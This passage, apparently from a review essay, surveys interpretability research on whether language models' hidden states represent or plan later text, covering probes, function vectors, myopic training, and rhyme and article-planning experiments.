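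They first averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. Then they spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "small" might come after "rich" and the examples no longer showed any consistent task. They ran the model on a spoiled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measured how far this brought back the right answer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later scored heads by the same method, averaging over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. In GPT-J, a fairly small open model from 2021, Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum

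*v*(*t*) = Σ *ā*(*j*, *t*),

where *j* runs over the chosen heads and *ā*(*j*, *t*) is the average output of head *j* on good prompts for that task.

The researchers could then add the vector to the network's activity while it processed a new word without any examples. In Williams's illustration, adding the vector for opposites while the model processes "common" makes it produce "rare". Todd and colleagues report that the vectors also trigger their tasks in ordinary text, and that adding vectors together can to some extent trigger a more complex task. The vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors.

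A function vector is therefore abstract and has a clear causal role. Whether it passes Ward's test depends on how we describe what it does. It may reach one outcome, an opposite, through different behaviours, since "down" and "rare" are different words. Or it may switch on a single fixed procedure, as a nerve cell switches on a muscle. It also provides little evidence about distant plans, because in these tasks the answer comes immediately after the word.

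Output features relate to text further ahead. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use the term for features that promote a particular output. For example, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model Claude began the line of verse that ended in that word.

According to Williams, both kinds of state have a directive function in the weaker, causal sense, but both can also be active while a model is only processing a prompt and producing no output. He considers the evidence for distance and abstraction fairly strong, although the distances are far shorter than thirty years. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), which summarizes the paper, gives a figure of at least ten tokens. In the interview, Williams also calls the case for planning fairly strong, at least for output features, while Friedman and Duede's summary makes it sound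 more doubtful. The case for commitment is the weakest, because features for several rival rhymes are active together and all influence the line.

He suspects that there may not be a clean yes or no answer to whether language models have intentions. But whether a state has future-directed content doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions. A person who hasn't decided between two holidays can still have thoughts about next summer. Similarly, a state that pushes a model towards "rabbit" without settling on it could be about a future word.

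### Whether internal evidence is enough

Friedman and Duede doubt that this kind of work can establish as much as it seems to. They say researchers pick an internal state, compare it with a list of properties that define a belief or an intention, and conclude that the model has one if enough of the list fits. They argue that such evidence is too fragile without a wide study of how the whole model behaves in different settings. A probe that reads "true" from a hidden state can't be used to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and we can find out which by seeing what the lawyer does when the stakes change.

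They make a similar point about Williams's verdict on commitment. People who have settled on a plan A often keep a plan B in mind and may carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. If "cat" still influences a line that ends in "hat", the model could be doing something comparable. The same internal finding is therefore compatible with both commitment and its absence.

Function vectors are less stable than they first appeared. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the results were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. A researcher who had found the vector for opposites in one format would have missed it in the other. Opielka and colleagues also found other vectors, likewise built from attention heads, that carry concepts more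 stably.

A model's behaviour can also provide evidence of what it intends. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a test in which a user tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack, and GPT-4 says to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 intended to get the user to call, its advice should change once the user says that an ambulance is already on its way.

But behaviour also fits more than one explanation. We can't tell from the output alone whether a network represents "accountant" before it writes "an" or has only a direct link between "financial records" and "an". Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal states is worth pursuing, but object to treating it as the whole explanation or even the largest part of it. The best reply is to vary the setting within experiments on internal states.

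Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, do this with computer code. They gave the open coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and stopped it just before it began the next job. They built a single vector from 122 attention heads at that point and inserted it into a run in another programming language. On average, the model then carried out the same job about 87% of the time, using the syntax of the new language. This is close to what Ward asks for, since Python and C++ code for the same job differ in more than punctuation. It also answers part of the fragility objection, because success is measured by what the model does in a setting the vector didn't come from. The test is somewhat circular, because the researchers had selected the heads for their ability to transfer between languages,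 though on simpler tasks.

When they inserted the vector into a separate run and asked the model what operation was under way, its descriptions were right about 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for the job began. This is limited evidence of looking ahead, because the prompt lists the jobs in order and anyone who reads it can also say what comes next. When Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped what a broader set of 250 heads received from the job list, the model switched to the other list's next job about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model keeps working out the current job from the instructions and the code so far, which suggests that it doesn't form a plan once and carry it forward.

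*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more directly. It compares a model's routes to a goal in two-dimensional grids of different sizes with the best possible routes, and also analyses the model's internal representations. Friedman and Duede's objection applies most strongly to findings that rest on one format or one kind of prompt, and much less to designs like these.

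### Five conditions for future-directed content

An experiment cited as evidence of future-directed content in a model's internal states should meet five conditions, two of which apply only to directive content.

1. Researchers can decode the later content from the state. The content has to vary from case to case, or a probe could succeed by always giving the same answer, as it could with 0, 2, 4, 6.

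2. Decoding beats what an outside reader gets from the same text. The network computes its hidden states from the text, so someone who could run the network would be able to recover everything in them. The fair comparison is with a reader who lacks this network, such as a person or a different language model. If that reader predicts the next step equally well, the probe may only have picked up what the words already make obvious.

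3. The state causes the later content. If researchers remove or replace the state, the later word or step should disappear or change accordingly. This applies to directive content only, since a forecast of rain doesn't make it rain.

4. The state shapes the steps in between so that they lead to the later content. Replacing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" inside the model, for instance, should turn the preceding "an" into "a". Ideally the model also still reaches its target when someone blocks the usual route. This condition, too, is only for directive content.

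5. The state can misfire. Suppose a state for 33 is active and the model ends up writing 32. Researchers then need independent grounds for calling the prediction wrong or the plan unfulfilled. Without them, one could just as well conclude that the state had been about 32 all along.

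## Later text that can be read from hidden states

Most of the evidence that hidden states carry information about later text comes from probes. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's states indicate, before it begins a story, which animal will appear in it. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write many prompts that ask for a story with an animal in it. Run the model on each prompt and save its hidden state at the last token, in every layer, before it writes anything.
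2. Let the model write the stories, and label each saved state with the animal that turned up.
3. Train a probe on most of these pairs to predict the animal from the state. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on the remaining prompts and compare its score with that of a simpler method, such as guessing.

Guessing which of four equally common animals a model will name is right 25% of the time. If a probe trained on the model's hidden states is right 65% of the time on new prompts, the states carry information about a word the model has yet to write. The probe's labels record what the model wrote, so if the model gets a sum wrong, the probe is correct only if it predicts that wrong answer.

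### The words after the next one

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state carries information about tokens beyond the next one. They knew of no earlier attempt to decode later tokens this way. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must help predict "New", but it might also contain information about "York".

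*Future Lens* tested three ways of reading later text from a single hidden state in GPT-J. The first used linear maps, trained on 100,000 positions, to predict either a later token or the final-layer state from which GPT-J would produce that token. The second ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", replaced the state at its last token with the state from the word "in" in the original text, and checked whether GPT-J began to write about New York. The third replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to extract as much as possible from the transplanted state.

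The learned prompt worked best, matching GPT-J's own choice for the token after next more than 48% of the time at its best layer. A bigram model, which predicts from how often one token follows another, matched it 20.1% of the time. The learned prompt was most accurate with states from the middle of the network, around layer 14, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Accuracy on names such as "New York" was 44%, no higher than on other text, so the result doesn't depend on long names alone.

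The 48% overstates what the state carries by itself. Pal and colleagues add "New" to the text before the network predicts "York" from the learned prompt, and all of GPT-J's later layers help with the prediction. The linear maps used only the state, and at layer 14 they were right about a quarter of the time, roughly five points better than the bigram model. All the test positions were places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text in such places is probably easier to predict in general. The bigram model also used almost none of the preceding text, which averaged 535 tokens. The experiment shows that one state often carries some information about the next few tokens, but it doesn't show how much of this a good reader could have guessed from the text.

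### Properties of a whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the answer that followed.

| What the probe predicted | What the model was asked to do | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer in tokens | Follow everyday instructions | No correlation |
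| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | No correlation |
| Which of four animals appears | Continue a story | 25% right |
| Which of five options the model picks | Explain briefly, then choose | 20% right |
| Whether the answer will be correct | Answer a hard multiple-choice question | 50% right |
| Whether the model's verdict will be correct | Discuss a factual claim, then agree or disagree | 50% right |

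The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base versions, which had no chat training. The probes predicted all six properties better than guessing would. For answer length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from datasets they were not trained on. For example, a probe trained on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, could predict the number of steps for problems from another dataset, MATH. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models.

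Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. Estimates from models without chat training barely correlated with the real lengths, and those from chat models were only slightly better. The probes predicted the lengths much better than either. This suggests that the hidden states contain information the models can't easily report, although the models have had little practice at counting tokens.

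In another test, the researchers applied the same probes at later points in the answer, as others have since done along a chain of thought. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an outline at the start, then more local writing, then a clearer view of the goal as the context grows. But they had trained these probes on states from the end of the prompt, so the probes would miss information that the model might keep in a different form while writing.

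Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction of this kind as "response planning". That is a weak criterion, and several of the properties have simpler explanations. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" needs a longer answer than a request for a capital city, so a hidden state that encodes the kind of question also carries information about answer length. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may be detecting that the question is hard. Dong and colleagues could predict correctness about equally well from all but the first few layers, which is consistent with this explanation, since a question's topic and difficulty may be detectable in early layers.

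The multiple-choice result has a different problem, which is that a model may work out the answer while it reads the question. In one question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the correct option for where he might go is B, "populated areas". The model's state could represent B as the right answer without representing that its own response will end in B. The right answer and the model's answer differ only when the model picks a wrong option, so a probe's score on those questions would be more informative than its overall score.

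Dong and colleagues are clear that they did not test whether the states influence what the model writes.

### Swapping the states

Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They took 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and asked models to add a sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600, and trained probes much like those of Dong and colleagues. They measured the probes by F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's guesses that are right with the share of real cases it finds. On Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. They scored close to 0.6 on two Qwen3 models and stayed below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

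They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. While a model processed the first prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If those states determined the animal, the model should write the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

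This is good evidence that the final states of the prompt do not determine which animal will appear. It is weaker evidence against planning in general, because all earlier positions kept their states from the first prompt, so the model could still attend to that story's opening sentence and choose an animal to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved, in which case researchers would have to change all of them. They also report that the swap worked better on Llama 3 8B than on the other models.

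They have a separate reason to doubt that the models were planning. The words before the animal's name would usually fit other animals too. In one story, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but a kitten or a squirrel could also have been small and curious, so a model could write "a small, curious" without having chosen an animal.

The swap tests only for directive content. A state that doesn't affect the animal might still predict it, though the state would have to contain more than what the prompt makes obvious.

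### How much the prompt already gives away

There is a limit on how much a hidden state can reveal about later text. Let *X* be the text so far, *H* a hidden state and *Y* the text that comes later. The mutual information I(*A*;*B*) measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. The network computes *H* from *X*, and nothing else feeds into *H*, so

I(*H*;*Y*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*).

A hidden state can't contain more information about later text than the text it was computed from, just as a summary of a novel can't reveal more about the sequel than the novel does. This limit also applies to the mutual information estimates researchers have used to study how far ahead hidden states carry information and how many possible continuations they encode.

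In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the limit is very high. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the answer, including the choice of animal. The information was therefore available before the network computed anything, though not in a form that most readers could use.

A network can make information easier to read. The text "48,173 × 90,211 =" determines a product, but few people can see its fifth digit at a glance. If a simple probe can read that digit from a hidden state, the network has presumably done most of the multiplication. Wu and colleagues refer to a theory of information under computational limits, which measures how much information a given class of models, such as linear models, can extract. By that measure, a hidden state can contain more extractable information than the text it was computed from.

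Researchers could test whether a probe does better than a model that has only the text by training another model to predict the animal from the story's opening sentence, with the same examples and labels. If the storytelling model puts a bird in every story set in a garden, for example, the text-only model could learn that habit as well as the probe does. Comparing the probe with guessing, as Dong and colleagues did, can't rule this out, and neither can comparing it with counts of word pairs.

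The comparison also depends on how strong the reader is. A probe can beat a weak reader too easily, while a strong language model may match the probe because it has carried out a similar computation in its own hidden states. If the probe only ties with a strong reader, its score is not evidence that the first model represents the later text, but the tie doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation.

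### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

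For the story animals, researchers could randomly assign an animal to each name in the opening sentences, so that every story about Mia gets "fox" and every story about Ben gets "bird". A probe could learn these pairings if the hidden states encode the name. If it predicted the assigned animals as accurately as the ones the model wrote, its accuracy would be weak evidence that the states encode the animal in advance.

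Dong and colleagues addressed part of this worry by varying the size of their probes. Performance levelled off at about 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property. This makes it less likely that the probes did most of the computation, but a small probe can still pick up an obvious clue in the prompt.

A good score on the real task and a poor one on the control task would show that the states hold the information in an accessible form. The network may still not use it, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, citing a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues. Interventions such as the swap can test whether the network uses the information, and training experiments can help explain how it got there.

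### Two explanations for early information

Wu and colleagues compare two explanations for why a hidden state contains information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes information at one position because it will help at later positions, even though that information doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the information that helps most with the next token also happens to help later, without any training pressure to prepare for later positions.

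A change to the training procedure can separate the two. In ordinary training, the learning signal is

Σ ∂ℓ(*j*)/∂θ(*i*), summed over all pairs of positions with *i* ≤ *j*,

where ℓ(*j*) is the prediction error at position *j* and θ(*i*) stands for the network's weights as it uses them at position *i*. Myopic training leaves out the terms in which a later error adjusts an earlier computation and keeps only those where *i* and *j* are equal. Later positions can still attend to earlier states, but their errors can't influence what the network learns to put in those states. Wu and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the myopia gap. A large gap indicates pre-caching, while a small one indicates that breadcrumbs are enough.

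They first built a task for which pre-caching should be necessary. A small two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers. At most steps, it only has to repeat the current number. At the other steps, which are chosen at random, it must compute sin(10*x*) for each of the previous ten numbers *x* and output the sum. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10*x*) in the first layer as each number arrives, then add up the last ten results in the second layer when they are needed. Calculating all ten at the last moment is much harder for a network of this size.

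The table gives the errors, scaled so that a network that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| How often the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% of steps | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% of steps | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| Every step | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The network learned the task with ordinary training, but with myopic training it did little better than outputting zero, and no better when the sum was needed at every step. The ordinarily trained network computed the sines in advance even when the sum was needed at only 1% of steps, which left a 90% chance that no step would use a given sine.

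Linear probes confirmed the mechanism. After the first layer, the state at each position carried the sine of the current number but not of earlier ones. After the second layer, it carried the earlier sines too. Control tasks are meant to detect probes that calculate the answer themselves, but these probes could not have done so, because a number has almost no linear correlation with the sine of ten times that number.

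The stored sine is information about a number the network has already read. A later step uses it, but it doesn't represent anything about that step, so pre-caching doesn't show that the network encodes future-directed content.

A hidden state that counts as a breadcrumb can still represent future text. If a model uses a state for "accountant" to predict "an", that state is a breadcrumb because it helps predict both the next token and a later one, yet it represents a later word. The term "breadcrumb" describes why training produced the information, not what the information is about.

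### Myopic training on language

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next token, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. On average, the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability.

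A version trained without access to earlier states had a loss of 5.33. Access to those states therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, about 94% as much. Most of what GPT-2 uses from earlier positions seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary training makes GPT-2 less accurate on the next token in exchange for better accuracy on later ones. They trained another network to predict only the next token, using a frozen, ordinarily trained GPT-2 to supply all the earlier states. This network's training did not reward preparing for later tokens, and its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. GPT-2 therefore loses very little accuracy at the current position by helping later predictions.

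The gap was larger on arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture to multiply four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers, the ordinary model got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. They also tested whether the models could use meaningless extra tokens by padding five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. The padding helped the ordinary model, which could apparently use the extra positions for computation, but it lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. This matters for chain of thought, which often consists of calculation and contains many easily predicted words, because a model could do useful computation at those words that has little to do with their meaning.

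Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. But part of the gap might come from disrupting what the models had already learned. They had gone through ordinary pretraining before being trained further on 10 million passages. If a large model already relied on pre-caching, myopic training would have to undo that and replace it in a limited time. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, far shorter than most chains of thought, so the models had little opportunity to prepare for anything distant.

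Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on TinyStories. Myopic training reached a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary training, and they conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. Part of the difference from the GPT-2 result may come from where the two groups blocked the learning signal. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the weights that turn an earlier state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked the signal after the keys and values, so later errors couldn't train those weights for use at earlier positions, which handicapped their myopic models more severely.

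Probes could read parts of speech and other grammatical information about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. But in the ordinary models, pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracked how far into the story the current passage was. Models may therefore need to prepare some information about a text's larger structure in advance, but not simple grammar.

### Information that arrives by another route

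Rofin and colleagues describe another explanation besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation is useful at token 40, training will strengthen it, and the network may then also perform it at token 12, where it serves no purpose. A probe at token 12 could therefore find information about the later text even though nothing at that position had rewarded the network for encoding it.

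Rofin and colleagues measured this in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Probes could read the other squares too, but less accurately. The researchers then retrained the network and estimated, at each step, how much each part of the learning signal had helped it to represent each square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the effect of next-move prediction at that position was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching had a small positive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale, and the interval for circuit sharing was 2.93 to 9.91.

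A hidden state may hold information that doesn't help predict the next token even if the network does very little pre-caching at that position. Researchers who find such information in a language model can't assume that pre-caching put it there.

### Preparing and predicting in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues developed an approximate test for finished models and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. They used a helper network to split its hidden states into features. They then removed one feature at a time and measured how far the model's predictions shifted at each later position. For each feature, they calculated

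*Q* = (total shift in predictions after the next token) ÷ (shift in the prediction of the next token).

If removing a feature shifts the next prediction by 0.2 and all later predictions by a total of 0.6 (invented figures), *Q* is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A high *Q* suggests that the feature mainly serves later positions, and a low *Q* that it mainly serves the next token. Many of the features with a very high or very low *Q* were related to code or other formal text. Strengthening high-*Q* features while the model was writing made it produce more code and punctuation than usual.

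Rofin and colleagues then asked whether these features also make later tokens readable. As Pal and colleagues had done with GPT-J, they trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from a single state, up to five tokens beyond the next one. For each feature, they measured how closely its direction matched the directions the map relied on most. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are readable, features with a high *Q* should have matched best. Instead, the correlation between *Q* and this match was negative at every distance, so these features contributed less to look-ahead than features that helped predict the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

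The result helps explain what Pal and colleagues found. A state that strongly predicts "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in" already makes "York" easy to guess, so the model doesn't need to prepare for "York" separately. The result also fits the sine task, where the information the network prepared was an input to a later calculation and would not have helped in guessing a later token directly.

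The result is less convincing as evidence that models don't plan. *Q* adds up effects on all later tokens, but the linear maps covered only a short distance, so a feature that mattered thirty tokens later could have a high *Q* and contribute nothing to the maps. A linear map would also miss a plan that the network has to combine with other states before it affects any word. And *Q* describes how a trained model behaves, so it can only suggest how a feature arose during training. The result applies best to the next few words of ordinary text in a small model. The balance could be different in mathematics and code, where preparation seems to matter more.

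### Training that rewards looking further ahead

All of this assumes that each hidden state is trained directly only to predict the next token. Some developers add outputs that predict tokens further ahead, a method called multi-token prediction that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024. In latent lookahead training, a method from Noci and colleagues, the model pauses at chosen positions before producing a token and feeds its hidden states back into the network for several steps. These steps are trained to predict the next several tokens of the real text.

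Objectives like these train a model to predict later tokens, so finding those tokens in a hidden state with a probe would be much less surprising than in GPT-J, and it would tell us little about models with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues' test would also need a new interpretation. Myopic training stops later positions from influencing earlier states, but with multi-token prediction the error at the earlier position already includes the later tokens. A model could therefore learn to represent them even if myopic training completely blocked that influence.

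Reinforcement learning may also indirectly encourage looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because teacher forcing supplies the correct text whatever the model predicts. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and favours "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it generated itself and has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may benefit more from preparing. Wu and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues ran their myopic training experiments only on fixed sequences, so the gaps they measured may understate the amount of pre-caching in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

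## Planned words and the sentences that lead to them

Unlike probes, interventions can show whether a network uses the information it contains about later words. Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what an internal state causes a model to write. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

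A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the representation probably plays no part in producing "is", which would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was called. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", however, the choice of "an" does depend on the noun that follows.

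### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of both kinds of planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised this line, writing about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. To find out, the researchers used a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce what a transformer's feed-forward blocks do. Each layer contains one of these blocks alongside attention, and the block processes every position separately. The transcoder's units serve as the features.

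Features for "rabbit" and the rival rhyme "habit" were both active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the researchers' interventions at that point. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they instead inserted a direction for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context.

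The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is evidence of backward planning, since each phrase suits the noun that follows it. The "green" result suggests that the state at the line break represents more than the sound of "grab it", because a word with a different sound also worked there. Later computation seems able to read a particular word from that position.

Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. Training the kind of transcoder used for Haiku also takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model. Later studies have therefore used open models, larger sets of prompts and, in some cases, simpler methods.

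### Choosing "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks in which a small word must agree with a later one.

| Task | Example prompt | Word in between | Planned word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
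| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (Spanish for "the sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest always chose "a". On the verb task, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters made no mistakes, while smaller ones produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". These smaller models could evidently work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

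For each prompt, the researchers traced a feature circuit, a graph showing which features strengthen which others and, in the end, the output. In a typical circuit from the largest model, features for "accountant" strengthened features that promote "an". To check that this mattered, they set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. If *z* lists the strengths of a layer's features before the change and *z*′ lists them afterwards, the intervention adds

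*W*(*z*′ − *z*)

to the output of that layer's feed-forward block, where *W* holds the transcoder's output weights.

Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is more common and a model can get it right by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Multiplying the planning features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they have part of the mechanism. When these models failed to write "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

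Most of the planning features' effect on the output must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all others, which blocks any indirect effect. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered performance as often as it raised it. These results count against the explanation that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the one that makes the model output "an", so that strengthening one directly strengthens the other. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is a less plausible explanation for "there is 1 dog left".

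The Spanish task mostly failed. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. A small test in Chinese went better. Chinese nouns take measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better.

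Maar and colleagues found similar effects on articles in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a method called activation steering. They wrote questions for pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", one of which takes "an" and the other "a". They then calculated

*s* = 1.5 × (*m*₂ − *m*₁),

where *m*₁ is the average hidden state near the end of questions about the first noun and *m*₂ is the average for the second. They added the steering vector *s* to the hidden state at a single position in a single layer. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "heart" a more frequent answer, and it also shifted the articles from "an" towards "a".

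But the vector may encode more than the answer. Questions about hearts and questions about eyes differ in topic, so adding *s* may partly change which question the model responds to. Even if the vector encodes only the answer, these experiments concern a word just one or two tokens ahead.

### Whether a line leads up to its rhyme

In a couplet, a model can plan a word further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen3 model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then asked their five models to write the second lines. The largest of the five produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

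The model's circuits looked more like improvisation than like the planning in the rabbit couplet. It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line break became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy over features for its sound. When the researchers strengthened the line-break features too early, all but the smallest of the models tested produced a rhyme more than two tokens early.

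They then tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, where they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for a sound from another couplet by 7. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

Those changes could be preparation for the new rhyme or a side effect. To find out, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the steered model complete each. If the changes were preparation, the model should have completed the altered line with the new rhyme more often than the original. It did so about equally often for both, so they found little backward planning.

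Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and gave the rest of that line to the model, without the first line and without steering. For instance, they cut "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after "every". If the line had prepared for its rhyme, the model should still favour words that rhyme with "trick". In all 23 models, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. When they had steered the couplet towards another rhyme, completions belonged to the new family at a similar rate. One steered line from Gemma 2 9B ended "bathed in a golden light" where the original had ended "where true joy will sing".

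Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which could produce the new rhyme after almost any words and hide a small amount of help from those words. The other test removed both the first line and the steering, so even slight help would show up. But a model could pass that test even if it began preparing for "light" only after writing "bathed in a", so the test doesn't show when the preparation began. Topic may also contribute, since lines that rhyme with "night" are often about darkness and stars, and a second line about stars is likely to end in "light" or "night" anyway.

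Hanna and Ameisen found some preparation over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in ordinary prose, the model sometimes wrote phrases like "had a recurring dream", in which the earlier words lead up to the target word, "dream". In the largest model, about 10% of the steered outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the words before it.

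Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the original couplet about the carrot to a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

### A rhyme to come or a word already read

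Rhymes are imperfect evidence that a model represents future words, because they depend on a word already in the text. After a line ending in "fright", the hidden state at "fright" presumably carries its sound, and the model can retrieve that sound when the next line needs a rhyme. Changing the state would change the rhyme even if nothing in the network represented a later word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the model's internal state at the last word of a couplet's first line with its state at the line break. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first words of the second line. In ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from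 word frequency.

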